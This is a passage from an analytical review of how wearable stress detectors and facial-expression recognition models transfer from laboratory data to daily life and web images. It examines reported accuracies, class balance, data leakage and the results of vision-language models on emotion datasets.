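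In the laboratory, the students rested with magazines and then took a version of the Trier test. They had to explain in Turkish why they would suit their ideal job, switch to English after two minutes, and count down from 1,022 in steps of 13. Afterwards they wore the wristband for twelve hours a day over seven days and rated five emotions every three hours. These daily-life recordings are the LD dataset.

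The team trained three kinds of model and tested all of them on daily life. These are the best accuracies with heart and skin signals combined:

| Training data | Training label | Accuracy in daily life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily life | Self-report | 71.4% |
| Laboratory | Phase of the session | 71.8% |
| Laboratory | Self-report | 74.6% |

However, the first row and the other two appear to use different test sets. The size of each test set can be inferred from the accuracies, as with FEEL. For models trained on daily-life data, all ten accuracies that involve heart data fit a test set of 126 sessions, while for models trained on laboratory data, 26 of the 30 accuracies fit one of 241.

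The paper says the team balanced the classes by randomly discarding relaxed sessions, which would explain why one set has 126 sessions rather than 241. A balanced set of 126 has 63 stressed sessions, which is 26% of 241 and close to the 27% of daily life that the students rated as stressful. So the team seems to have balanced the data for the models trained on daily life, but tested the laboratory models on all 241 sessions.

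If so, a model that always answers "relaxed" scores 50% on the first test and about 73% on the second. The daily-life model beats that score by 21 percentage points, and the best laboratory model beats it by one or two. The higher accuracy of laboratory training is then no evidence that it works better. Accuracy alone doesn't show that it works worse either, since a model can score the same as one that always answers "relaxed" while catching many stressed sessions and raising many false alarms. The daily-life model also had an advantage, because the team pooled all the students' sessions before dividing them into training and test sets. The model had therefore usually trained on other sessions from the students it was tested on.

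The team also concludes that laboratory self-reports make better training labels than the phases of the session, because the daily-life labels are self-reports too. This is reasonable in principle, but class balance may again explain the result. The students rated 71.5% of the laboratory data as relaxed, so a model trained on their ratings might simply predict "relaxed" more often, which would raise its score on a test where 73% of sessions are relaxed.

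A small neural network trained on the phases of the laboratory session, using only heart data, correctly classified just 34% of daily-life sessions, so it must have labelled more than half of the relaxed sessions as stressed. The students had sat with magazines during the laboratory baseline, and few people sit that still through a normal day. A threshold that separates reading from a stress test can therefore classify much of ordinary life as stress. Adding skin conductance raised the same network's accuracy to 65%.

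### Activity as context

The obvious remedy is to give the model information about what the wearer is doing. Gjoreski and colleagues did this with a two-stage detector. In the first stage, the laboratory-trained classifier classified short windows of bodily signals while an activity recogniser ran alongside it. The second stage made the final decision using the classifier's recent outputs, the wearer's activity and other context. Apparent stress while the wearer climbed the stairs could then count for less than the same reading at a desk. Accuracy in daily life rose from 76% to 92%, above the 83% the detector had reached in the laboratory.

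Mishra and colleagues (2018) found something similar without any laboratory data. They recorded the heart activity of 23 people for three days with a Moto 360 smartwatch, and adding the type of activity raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.76, according to the 2020 survey by Can and colleagues.

These are the largest recoveries in the early literature, and the mechanism is sound. But activity data can help either by correcting the bodily signals for exertion or by predicting the label by itself. Students may report more stress at their desks than on a walk, in which case a model given only "sitting" or "walking" would beat chance without any bodily signals. Testing a model with activity as the only input would distinguish between these two effects. The 92% accuracy is also hard to interpret without the class balance, because if the wearers were stressed in fewer than 8% of the periods, a detector that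 never raised an alarm would be more accurate.

Another approach is to discard the windows that movement has spoiled. The 2020 study removed any two-minute window in which more than 10% of the heartbeat intervals were faulty, and used a separate classifier to find distorted skin conductance. The Augsburg team's 2025 paper describes a stricter version that uses the accelerometer to exclude all periods of strong movement. Discarding data improves the signals that remain, but the detector's accuracy then applies only to the parts of the day when the wearer was fairly still. A developer should report how much of the day that is.

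### Which losses can be compared

In daily life, cStress lost 18 percentage points of accuracy and the wrist detector of Gjoreski and colleagues lost seven. This difference does not show that the wrist detector is more robust. Accuracy depends on how common stress was in each test, which probably differed both between the studies and between the laboratory and the field. The labels also differed, since Gjoreski and colleagues trained on the known phases of a laboratory session, while cStress used self-reports.

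The fall in correlation that Li and colleagues found doesn't convert into percentage points. The Augsburg and Torino losses can't be compared with each other either, because one study reports F1 weighted over both classes and the other apparently reports it for stress alone. Within the Torino study, a fall on one target can be compared with the floor for that target, but raw falls on different targets can't be compared. A loss of 0.1 from 0.69 on AffectiveRoad removes the whole margin above the floor, while the same loss from 0.96 on WESAD leaves most of it.

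How a model is tested in the laboratory can affect its accuracy more than moving it into daily life does. In *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device*, Mattern, Jackson and colleagues (2023) asked 45 people to relive emotional memories while wearing an Empatica wristband. Their classifier identified which of four emotions was present up to 75% of the time when it had trained on other segments from the same people, but only 32% of the time for new people, where guessing would give 25%. The room, task and device were the same in both tests. Comparing the first kind of laboratory score with a field score from new people would therefore suggest a large drop in accuracy from the move to daily life, even if the move itself had no effect.

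## Do constrained tasks bridge the laboratory and daily life?

A constrained task can replace field data when the model is meant for a single kind of event that researchers can stage, such as a job interview or a talk. Models trained on one staged social event often work well on another, but there is no good evidence yet that they work as well on an ordinary day. They may also succeed partly by detecting speech instead of stress.

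### What a constrained task keeps and what it changes

The mock job interview in ForDigitStress is a typical compromise between the laboratory and daily life. It has a known start and end, every participant has to sell the same pen, and the researchers can fit the sensors properly and take saliva samples on schedule, as they could in a laboratory test. But participants also have a goal they recognise from daily life, and they talk to a stranger they could disappoint, in a conversation that can go wrong. WESAD's countdown is stressful too, but few people ever have to do anything like it.

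Constrained tasks still differ from daily life. A mock interview has lower stakes than a real one because no job depends on it. The script also determines how common stress is in the data. The interview supplies more than half of the ForDigitStress data that Prajod and colleagues used, but interviews take up far less of most people's days.

Freer behaviour can also spoil the signals. Prajod and colleagues left skin conductance out of their study because models using it did poorly on some datasets, including ForDigitStress, even without transfer. They suspect arm movements made the signal noisy.

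Constrained tasks also have little in common with one another. FEEL's constrained group combines interviews with physical exercise, so the group's F1 of 0.88 on daily-life data would not show how well models transfer from interviews alone, even if it beat the score from giving the same answer every time.

### Transfer between interviews, talks and office work

In *Stressor Type Matters!*, Prajod and colleagues tried to find out which differences between datasets stop a stress detector from transferring. They compared four:

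| Dataset | People used | Stressful part | Calm part | Average stress level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WESAD | 15 | Speech and arithmetic before a panel, 10 min | Magazines and funny clips, 26.5 min | 18.5 out of 24 |
| ForDigitStress | 40 | Job interview, 25 min | End of the session, 15–20 min | 5.4 out of 10 |
| VerBIO | 45 | Talk to a real audience, 2–5 min | Relaxation, 4–6 min | 46 out of 80 |
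| SWELL-KW | 22 | Office work with interruptions or a deadline, 75 min | Office work, 45 min | 3.5 out of 10 |

The first three rely on social evaluation, the fear of being judged. In SWELL-KW, people wrote reports and presentations, and the main stressor was mental effort. In one session they received eight emails, many of them irrelevant. In another they had two-thirds of the time allowed in the neutral session.

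The team computed 22 features of heart rate variability from each 60-second window and trained a random forest, a linear classifier and a small neural network. It used ECG to compare WESAD with SWELL-KW, and PPG to compare the three social datasets. The table gives the best F1 of the three models:

| Tested on | Signal | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
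| WESAD | PPG | 0.78 | 0.79 (ForDigitStress), 0.78 (VerBIO) |
| ForDigitStress | PPG | 0.81 | 0.82 (VerBIO), 0.77 (WESAD) |
| VerBIO | PPG | 0.95 | 0.90 (WESAD), 0.86 (ForDigitStress) |
| WESAD | ECG | 0.84 | 0.56 (SWELL-KW) |
| SWELL-KW | ECG | 0.67 | 0.47 (WESAD) |

These F1 scores must be averages over both classes. If F1 were calculated for stress alone, an F1 of 0.79 with 82% accuracy on WESAD would require 34% of the windows to be correctly detected stress, but stress makes up no more than about 30% of them. With averaged F1, always giving the same answer would score about 0.4 on each dataset and random guessing just under 0.5, so the models transfer between social datasets better than chance. The ForDigitStress model's F1 and accuracy on WESAD imply a balanced accuracy of about 80%.

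The best SWELL-KW model reached only about 56% on the same measure. Its plain accuracy was 68%, lower than a model would get by always predicting "no stress". In the other direction, the WESAD models did no better than chance on SWELL-KW.

Pooling the datasets gave a similar pattern. Training on all three social datasets together raised F1 on WESAD from 0.78 to 0.82, left it unchanged on ForDigitStress and lowered it by 0.04 on VerBIO. Adding SWELL-KW to the WESAD training data lowered the WESAD score from 0.84 to 0.72 and did not improve the SWELL-KW score.

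The VerBIO scores are probably too high. The team normally rescaled features using five minutes of calm data, but many VerBIO participants had less than that, so it seems to have scaled each feature to the full range of their calm data. Every calm window must then fall between 0 and 1 on every feature, while a stressful window can fall outside. A model could score well by treating values outside that range as stress. In the other datasets, the scaling didn't use most of the calm test data, so this can't explain the transfer between WESAD and ForDigitStress.

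### Is it the type of stressor?

Prajod and colleagues conclude that the primary stressor affects transfer most, and that sensor brand and stress intensity have little effect within the range they tested. They advise developers to match the stressor when choosing training data. The failure of models to transfer between WESAD and SWELL-KW is well established, since two earlier studies also found it. Its cause is less clear, because this is the only pair with different stressors and the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

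Class balance is unlikely to explain the poor transfer between WESAD and SWELL-KW. Stress makes up 27% of the recording time in WESAD and 63% in SWELL-KW, but it makes up about 60% in ForDigitStress, which transfers well to and from WESAD. The researchers also weighted the classes during training to offset the imbalance.

The sensor is harder to rule out. The interview data came from a different brand of PPG sensor with less than half the Empatica's sampling rate, and the models still transferred. But the pair of datasets where transfer failed used ECG, and the team never tested social stress with ECG across datasets. It could have used VerBIO's ECG recordings, which would also have provided a second pair with different stressors, VerBIO and SWELL-KW.

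Low stress intensity is a more serious alternative explanation for the WESAD models' failure on SWELL-KW. SWELL-KW participants did not report high stress, even in sessions labelled as stressful. A model trained and tested on SWELL-KW reached only 69% accuracy, compared with about 63% for always answering "stress", so it had learned little about stress that could transfer to another dataset. In a preprint of the paper, Prajod and colleagues acknowledge that the low intensity may have contributed to the failure.

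The most worrying alternative explanation is that the models may detect talking instead of stress, as already suspected in WESAD. In all three social datasets, the stressful windows come mostly from people talking, and the calm ones from people reading, watching clips, relaxing or sitting through the end of a session. In SWELL-KW, people did the same desk work in every session. A model that detected talking from the heartbeat would therefore transfer among the three social datasets and fail on SWELL-KW, which matches the results.

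The team could check this with data it already has. VerBIO includes a preparation phase before each talk, when participants were presumably nervous but not yet speaking. If the models have learned to recognize social stress, they should detect some of it in this phase. The ECG study by Uendes and colleagues is discouraging, since its models transferred poorly to people waiting silently to sing.

A study by Mishra and colleagues, as described by Prajod and colleagues, gives better evidence that the stressor matters. ECG models trained on mental arithmetic worked well on arithmetic in another dataset. Their performance dropped by roughly 20 to 40% when the test also included sudden noises and putting a hand in cold water. This happened even within the same dataset, where the people and sensors stayed the same and no one had to give a speech. The study also found a drop of 15 to 30% from ECG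 to PPG datasets with the same arithmetic stressor, so the type of sensor matters too.

### Three social tasks with the same people

In *Are Anxiety Detection Models Generalizable?*, Sahu, Gupta and Lone (2025) tested whether matching the stressor is enough for a model trained on one social task to work on another, with the same people in the same room. In groups of three, 102 students in India gave a short impromptu speech, held a six-minute discussion and then had individual three-minute interviews. They wore ECG and skin conductance sensors and gave five ratings of their anxiety after each task. The team labelled a student as anxious in a task if those ratings added up to at least 15 out of 25.

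The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random anxious window above a random calm one (chance is 0.5). The best models reached 0.79 to 0.82 within a task but only 0.57 to 0.65 across tasks, even though the team used the test results to pick the best cross-task models from dozens of combinations of features and classifiers.

The drop may be smaller than it looks. The paper doesn't say whether the within-task test kept all of a student's windows in either the training set or the test set. If it didn't, a model could have recognised the student instead of the anxiety, because every window from one student in one task has the same label. But the scores across tasks are low even without that comparison, and the model had already trained on the students in those tests too.

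Matching the training task to the test task did not help either. On another team's public-speaking dataset, models trained on the students' speeches reached 0.62, while those trained on the discussions reached 0.67. The difference is too small to show that discussions are better training data, but it does not support the advice to match tasks.

These results are compatible with those of Prajod and colleagues because the models had to classify different things. Prajod and colleagues' models had to distinguish a stressful event from a calm one. In Sahu and colleagues' data, everyone took part in the same event, so the models had to identify who found it frightening without contrasts such as speech against rest. A constrained task with a well-timed label can therefore produce a model that recognises interviews in general but can't distinguish a terrified candidate from a relaxed one.

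### The same people in two settings

In most cross-dataset tests, the people and the sensor change along with the setting. Researchers can remove both differences by recording the same people with the same device in the laboratory and in the field. They can then train one model on the laboratory data and another on the field data, and test both on the same field recordings from people left out of training.

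If the models had similar amounts of training data, a difference between the two scores then can't come from the people or the device. It must come from the setting or from a change in the task or the label. The Istanbul study of 14 students had this design, but it apparently tested its two kinds of model on different sets of sessions, so their scores can't be compared in this way.

For *Unobtrusive measurement of cognitive load and physiological signals in uncontrolled environments* (2024), Anders, Moontaha and colleagues collected data from 24 people both in the laboratory and during their own work. These data are called the Unobtrusive dataset in FEEL. In the laboratory, participants did mental arithmetic, Sudoku and two standard attention and memory tests, each in an easy and a hard version. They then took home an Empatica wristband and a headband that records brain activity, and wore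 them for about four hours while they worked, mostly reading, programming and processing data.

In these recordings, quality depended a lot on who fitted the sensor. The share of good pulse data fell from 69% in the laboratory to 51% outside. Some participants seem to have left the protective cap on the sensor. The share of good skin conductance data, however, rose from 81% to 94%.

Anders and colleagues trained a separate model for each person and setting. Average accuracy was 71% in the laboratory and 74% during people's own work, which they suggest may be because people care more about their real tasks. A difference in class balance is a simpler explanation. The reported precision (76%) and recall (90%) for people's own work imply that about two-thirds of that data belonged to one class. Always choosing the more common class would therefore be about 68% accurate for people's own work,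 compared with about 50% in the laboratory. The models were more accurate than this by about 20 percentage points in the laboratory but only about six during people's own work. These are rough estimates because the published figures are averages over people.

The labels also differed between settings. In the laboratory, they were the difficulty levels the researchers had chosen, while outside they came from participants' ratings. The paper reports no test of laboratory models on people's own work, but the data are public, so anyone could run one.

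A follow-up study also kept the task the same. In *Generalised machine learning models outperform personalised models for cognitive load classification*, Anders, Bhaduri and Arnrich (2025) asked ten students to read and summarise texts in the laboratory and in places of their own choosing. The easy texts were short stories and the hard ones were scientific papers. F1 for classifying workload as low or high ranged from 0.33 to 0.91 on held-out participants. The paper gives no separate score for transfer between places. This design would isolate the effect of place better than any other described here, but ten people are too few to measure a modest loss in performance.

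VerBIO varies the audience instead of the place. Its organisers planned for each participant to speak to a real audience, then to virtual ones, then to a real one again, using the same sensors. A model might do worse on the virtual talks because the audience was less frightening or because the speaker had got used to speaking. The final talk helps to separate these explanations, because the audience is real again but the speaker has still had practice. Prajod and colleagues used only the first real session, partly because many participants dropped out, so their results don't show whether stress in front of a virtual audience resembles stress in front of a real one.

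*REVELIO* (Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues, 2025), a study of mental workload, provides the clearest available result on changing the task while keeping the equipment constant. It used recordings from a memory test, a driving simulator and two video games, *Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*. Both the players and the drivers also took the memory test. The drivers' recordings come from an earlier dataset, *ADABase*. Models trained on several tasks gave reliable probabilities on those tasks. When the team left the target task out of training, the classifier's performance collapsed in some applications. The device can't be the cause, so part of what the models learned was specific to the tasks they were trained on.

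The same study also shows how to build a fairer constrained task. Before each game, participants watched recorded gameplay while pressing controller buttons at random, so their hands and eyes were busy without much mental effort. Oppelt and colleagues used this baseline instead of rest because a model trained to tell games from rest could have learned to detect play instead of workload. With this baseline, heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals reached an AUROC of only 0.62, while eye tracking reached 0.83. Bodily signals may look much more informative in datasets that compare a demanding activity with rest.

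### When a constrained task is enough

A developer of a tool for practising interviews or talks can reasonably start with data from constrained tasks. These tasks involve the same kind of event that the tool will be used for, the event has a clear beginning, and a few calm minutes beforehand are easy to record. Prajod and colleagues suggest a similar approach for factories where people work with robots. Recording stress there would disrupt production, but developers can ask workers what they find stressful and look for an existing dataset with a similar stressor. They should also check that the calm part of that dataset includes the talking and lifting that workers do when they are not stressed.

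Constrained data are a poor substitute if the tool has to estimate how stressed a person feels. Everyone who does an interview gets the same label, however stressed they feel, and Sahu and colleagues' results suggest that models struggle with differences between people doing the same thing. In that case, the developer needs stress ratings from the people who will use the tool, or from similar people in the same situation.

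For a watch worn all day, training on an interview dataset replaces one narrow setting with another. The model may stop classifying every conversation as a Trier test, but it may classify a cheerful phone call as an interview. Data from drives through real traffic are also narrow. In the Torino study, the best model transferred to the AffectiveRoad drives only matched a baseline that always gives the same answer.

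Constrained tasks may be more useful for testing a stress-detecting watch than for training it. Researchers can stage the situations that are hardest to label in the field, such as a relaxed conversation, a brisk walk with no deadline or a silent wait before bad news. A watch that raises an alarm during the conversation and the walk but misses the stress of the wait is not ready for daily use. Passing would not prove that the watch is ready, but a staged test takes an afternoon, and its failures are much easier to explain than failures in the field.

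## Do face models trained on posed expressions work on faces found in the wild?

Models trained on posed faces do badly on photographs and video from the web. Models trained on web images do much better there, and they do about as well on posed faces as models trained on other posed faces. Newer networks score higher than older ones on the dataset they were trained on, but they don't clearly transfer better to other datasets.

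Face models have an easier task than wearable stress detectors when moving from laboratory to in-the-wild data, because their labels describe how the face looks in both settings. The label for a posed face is the expression a researcher asked for, and the label for a face in the wild is the expression an onlooker sees in the photograph.

### Twelve datasets, 132 pairs

Suresh, Yeo and Ong (2021) report the most systematic early test in *Critically examining the Domain Generalizability of Facial Expression Recognition models*. Of the 34 earlier papers they found, only nine used five or more datasets, and most of those nine tried only some of the possible combinations.

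The six laboratory datasets contain posed expressions. JAFFE, for instance, has 213 photographs of ten Japanese women, and KDEF has 980 of 70 amateur actors. The six in-the-wild datasets include SFEW (film stills), RAF-DB (photographs from Flickr), Aff-Wild2 (frames from YouTube reaction videos) and AffectNet (287,401 images from three search engines). The labels are anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral, though two of the datasets, GEMEP and EmotioNet, have no neutral images.

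The team started with ResNet-50, a standard image network, already trained to tell people's faces apart. They trained it further on one dataset and tested it on each of the others, repeating this for all 132 pairs. Accuracy averaged 76.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 42.0% when they came from different ones. Random guessing among seven classes would give 14.3%.

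On average, accuracy depended more on where the training data came from than on whether the training and test settings matched. Models trained on one laboratory dataset averaged 33% on in-the-wild datasets and only 40% on other laboratory datasets. Models trained on one in-the-wild dataset averaged 46% on laboratory datasets and 50% on other in-the-wild datasets. The model trained on KDEF got 90% of KDEF right, but 42% of Oulu-CASIA, another posed dataset, and 40% of RAF-DB, an in-the-wild dataset, so most of the drop came from changing datasets rather than from leaving the laboratory.

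### Training on five datasets, then eleven

Suresh and colleagues then pooled five datasets from one setting, and finally all eleven datasets other than the target. These are the percentage accuracies on in-the-wild faces. The first column is a range because there are six ways to choose five of the six laboratory datasets.

| Tested on | Five laboratory datasets | Five in-the-wild datasets | All eleven others | Same dataset | Always the commonest label |
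| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EmotioNet | 72.1–80.0 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 89.1 | about 67 |
| SFEW | 26.0–31.1 | 53.5 | 54.7 | 45.7 | about 21 |
| RAF-DB | 47.2–50.6 | 78.9 | 78.6 | 85.3 | about 39 |
| Aff-Wild2 | 26.9–35.7 | 60.6 | 60.3 | 58.5 | 41 |
| FER-2013 | 34.5–40.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 70.5 | about 25 |
| AffectNet | 40.4–43.3 | 48.0 | 48.6 | 55.8 | 14 |

The last column comes from the published class shares, mostly those of the training images. On Aff-Wild2, every laboratory-trained model did worse than a model that always predicts "neutral". About two-thirds of the EmotioNet images are labelled "happy", so the 72% to 80% there is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems. AffectNet's test images are spread evenly over the seven classes, so 40% there is good evidence that some of what a model learns from posed faces carries over to web photographs.

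Posed laboratory images add almost nothing to the accuracy of a model already trained on web photographs when it is tested on in-the-wild faces. Adding all six laboratory datasets to five in-the-wild ones changed accuracy on the sixth in-the-wild dataset by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

In the other direction, with a laboratory dataset as the target, adding the six in-the-wild datasets to the other five laboratory ones raised accuracy by about eight points on average. The laboratory datasets together have fewer than 4,000 images and the in-the-wild ones about 368,000, so the difference between the two directions may be due more to the amount of data than to whether it came from a laboratory.

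Suresh and colleagues note that in-the-wild training gave the best result on every target. For laboratory targets, this compares the best of six in-the-wild models with a single laboratory model. The six models were trained without posed photographs, but their average result is still better than the laboratory model's on three of the laboratory datasets, equal on JAFFE, and only slightly worse on CK+ and KDEF.

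Training on all eleven other datasets gave an average accuracy of 65.6%, 10.8 points below the within-dataset figure. A second network gave similar results. A domain-generalisation method, which trains the network to produce features that can't be used to tell which dataset an image came from, changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Its effect on individual datasets ranged from 3.3 points worse to 3.9 points better.

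### Why models score higher on posed faces

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the models scored 83% to 91% on five of the six posed datasets, but reached that range on only two of the in-the-wild datasets, EmotioNet and RAF-DB.

Posed faces are easier to classify, largely regardless of the model's quality, because people who pose for a researcher usually exaggerate their expressions, face the camera and sit in even light. The label is the expression they were asked to make, so few cases are ambiguous. In a photo from the web, a half-turned face with parted lips might show surprise or fear, or the person might be talking, and a model can be marked wrong for a reasonable answer that the annotator did not choose.

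The way the images were split for training and testing may also raise scores on the posed datasets. Suresh and colleagues made their own splits for these datasets and don't say whether they kept all of a person's images in the same set. KDEF has two photographs of each actor making each expression, and GEMEP consists of frames taken about half a second apart from the same video clips. If the team split these images at random, a model could have trained on near-copies of many test images.

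| Tested on | Images per person | Five laboratory datasets | Five in-the-wild datasets | All eleven others | Same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IASLab | about 29 | 66.5 | 65.8–80.4 | 80.4 | 91.2 |
| GEMEP | about 27 | 23.1 | 30.0–36.2 | 34.6 | 83.1 |
| JAFFE | about 21 | 48.2 | 40.0–50.9 | 51.8 | 90.9 |
| KDEF | 14 | 76.9 | 64.7–78.2 | 83.9 | 89.8 |
| Oulu-CASIA | 7 | 55.0 | 58.2–67.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
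| CK+ | 3 or 4 | 87.7 | 78.2–90.5 | 88.6 | 90.9 |

The pattern fits a leak of this kind. The three datasets with the most images per person have the largest gaps between the last two columns. The gap is less than a point for Oulu-CASIA, which has one image of each person per expression, so the training set can't contain a second photograph of the same pose. But CK+ has even fewer images per person and still gives 91%, so a leak can't be the whole explanation. Six datasets are also too few to be conclusive, and some test sets are tiny. JAFFE's has 22 images, so each one is worth 4.5 percentage points.

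AffectNet gives the clearest evidence that a high score on a model's own dataset does not mean a better model. The model trained on AffectNet got only 55.8% of that dataset's test images right, the second-lowest such score of the twelve. Yet AffectNet was the best single training set for eight of the other eleven datasets, and its model scored 78% on KDEF and 80% on both IASLab and RAF-DB. The model scored low on AffectNet partly because "happy" makes up 47% of the training images but only a seventh of the test images.

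### Commercial services

Suresh and colleagues gave the same test images to three commercial services. On average, Amazon Rekognition was 30 points less accurate than the within-dataset models, Megvii's Face++ 25 points and Microsoft Azure 17. The Azure figure covers only seven datasets because Microsoft withdrew its emotion service in June 2022, during the study. One of the company's reasons was that the link between expression and feeling doesn't generalise across uses, regions and groups of people.

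A model trained on a dataset has an advantage on that dataset's test images, so it is fairer to compare Rekognition and Face++ with the model trained on the eleven other datasets. They still scored about 19 and 14 points below it. Part of the gap arises because Rekognition has no "neutral" category, so it could not correctly classify 41% of the Aff-Wild2 images, and because Face++ found no face in 68% of the FER-2013 images.

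Suresh and colleagues cite a study in which Dupré and colleagues tested eight commercial products on one database of posed expressions and one of spontaneous expressions, without neutral faces. The products were right 48% to 62% of the time and did better on the posed expressions. Human observers also made mistakes, but were right 72.5% of the time.

### Has transfer improved since 2021?

Most recent work no longer trains on posed faces. The review *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026) describes in-the-wild data as the closest available match to real use and the standard benchmark for new methods. As a result, recent tests mostly measure transfer from one in-the-wild dataset to another.

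In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three networks, POSTER++, DAN and DMUE, on AffectNet, RAF-DB or ExpW (a collection of 91,793 web images). Each network's developers had reported state-of-the-art accuracy. POSTER++ averaged 77% on the dataset it had trained on and 58% on the other two. DAN averaged 66% and 50%, and DMUE 69% and 53%.

Both teams moved models between RAF-DB and AffectNet, apparently with the same standard test images, so their results show roughly what has changed:

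| Network | RAF-DB, trained on it | RAF-DB, trained on AffectNet | AffectNet, trained on it | AffectNet, trained on RAF-DB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 (Suresh and colleagues) | 85% | 80% | 56% | 45% |
| DMUE | 80% | 62% | 62% | 45% |
| DAN | 76% | 65% | 62% | 40% |
| POSTER++ | 92% | 75% | 67% | 49% |

POSTER++ beats the plain ResNet-50 by 7 and 11 points when both models are trained and tested on the same dataset. When the training and test datasets differ, it scores 5 points lower than ResNet-50 on RAF-DB and 4 points higher on AffectNet. The results for DAN and DMUE are less informative, because both score below ResNet-50 on RAF-DB even when trained on it, and Jamróz and colleagues may not have trained them as well as their developers did.

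Other laboratories report similar results. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Transferable Facial Emotion Representations from Large-Scale Semantically Rich Captions*, list nine methods that reached 43% to 52% on AffectNet after training on RAF-DB, and five that reached 56% to 73% on RAF-DB after training on AffectNet. The best AffectNet result clearly improves on 45%, but none of the RAF-DB results reaches ResNet-50's 80%. Medicharla and Yilmaz (2025), in *MotivNet*, also say that leading models generalise poorly. They report competitive results across datasets with a model built on a network pretrained on many images of people.

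Better networks therefore mostly fit a particular dataset more closely, and part of what they fit is probably its annotators' habits. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face for a given emotion differs between datasets because each team labelled its images by its own conventions. This is concept shift, and no network can remove it without information about how the target dataset's annotators label images.

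### Models with no emotion training

A vision-language model such as GPT or Gemini answers questions about an image in text. It can name an expression without training on an emotion dataset, so it has no source dataset to overfit. The table compares Sun and colleagues' figures for GPT-4V and Gemini, tested without such training, with those for Suresh and colleagues' network, which was trained on eleven other datasets.

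| Tested on | ResNet-50, eleven other datasets | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4V | EmoCapCLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CK+ (posed) | 89% | 83% | 70% | 82% |
| JAFFE (posed) | 52% | 62% | – | 58% |
| RAF-DB (web) | 79% | 71% | 76% | 70% |
| SFEW (films) | 55% | 52% | 57% | 49% |
| AffectNet (web) | 49% | 53% | – | 53% |

Sun and colleagues trained their own model, EmoCapCLIP, to match 107,134 faces from films with written descriptions of their expressions. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote those descriptions, so the two models' similar scores are unsurprising. The posed rows are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different test images from CK+ and JAFFE.

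So models with no emotion training do about as well on an unfamiliar dataset as a network trained on eleven others. They also show no consistent gap between posed faces and faces found in the wild. Gemini does better on CK+ than on RAF-DB but worse on JAFFE, and GPT-4V does worse on CK+ than on RAF-DB. Their performance depends more on the particular dataset than on the setting it comes from. On video, EmoCapCLIP did somewhat better on acted laboratory clips (35% to 50% recognised, averaged across emotions) than on in-the-wild clips (30% to 42%), but these datasets don't all use the same emotions.

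These models are old, and newer ones do well on posed photographs. *Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* tested three of these newer models on NimStim, a dataset of posed expressions. According to EMHIC Global's summary, *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, GPT-4o got 86% right, Gemini 2.0 Experimental 84% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 74%.

Tests of even newer models are small or use different tasks. AIMultiple, an industry research site, tested twelve models on 70 labelled photographs in 2026. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest at 67%, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 63% and GPT-5.6 Terra at 62%. The best model in January 2026 had scored 69% on the same photographs, and AIMultiple concludes that the top score has not changed. With only 70 photographs, none of the differences between the twelve models is statistically significant, and a real improvement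 of several points could easily go unnoticed.

Scores for vision-language models also depend on the prompt. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, reanalysed a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits on which four psychology experts had rated 40 emotions. The benchmark scores models by weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the five emotions that the experts agree on most, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.00 with a prompt that required exactly 25 emotions for every face, and 0.43 with a prompt that did not.

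Hallmen and colleagues then asked eleven open models about one emotion at a time and used the probability each model assigned to the answer "yes". This raised the models' average from 0.43 to 0.55, above the 0.47 agreement between two experts. On real photographs of posed expressions, the same change raised accuracy by only 3 points, and it lowered accuracy by about 2 points when the team left out neutral faces. A difference of a few points between a vision-language model and a trained network may therefore come from the prompt.

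### Were the test images in the training data?

Vision-language models are trained on web images, and the in-the-wild datasets also come from the web. *Reading Smiles* (2025) tested ten such models on part of AffectNet. GPT-4o did best, and several mid-sized models matched or beat a network built for expression recognition. The paper cautions that AffectNet may have been in the models' pretraining data, which makes these comparisons inconclusive.

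A model can benefit from earlier exposure to AffectNet's photographs without having seen the label files. The photographs came from searches for emotion words, so many of them probably appeared next to such a word on the original page. A model trained on images and their surrounding text may therefore have seen a photograph together with something close to its label.

Ordinary networks could have a milder version of this problem. AffectNet and FER-2013 were both collected by searching for emotion words, so they may share photographs, and any overlap would make transfer between them look better than it is.

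New recordings are the best protection against memorisation. *Chehre* (2026) contains 2,111 videos of expressions prompted by emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the dominant expression in 43.5% of them and GPT-5.6 Terra in 42.7%. Scores are higher elsewhere, but this comparison doesn't show that memorisation is the reason, because the answer options differ and GPT-5.6 Terra received still frames instead of video. New photographs with the usual seven labels would be a much better test.

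### Which errors remain

Nearly every model recognises happiness easily, but fear is hard to recognise. On NimStim, the three language models mistook fear for surprise in 36% to 52% of cases. Jamróz and colleagues found the same confusion when they moved POSTER++ from RAF-DB to AffectNet, where the model also mistook sad faces for neutral or disgusted ones. Wide eyes and an open mouth occur in both fear and surprise, and human annotators also confuse the two emotions. In AIMultiple's test, the weak point was anger, which the models recognised only 22% of the time.

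Models transfer worst on rare emotions. Fear makes up about 2% of the training images in RAF-DB, Aff-Wild2 and AffectNet. POSTER++ reached 73% accuracy on ExpW but a macro-F1 of 0.50. When Jamróz and colleagues trained it on ExpW and tested it on AffectNet, it labelled far too many faces neutral and did worst on anger, disgust and fear, the rarest classes in ExpW. More general training doesn't fix this, because the web has the same imbalance. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) argues that web-scale pretraining makes the bias towards common emotions worse.

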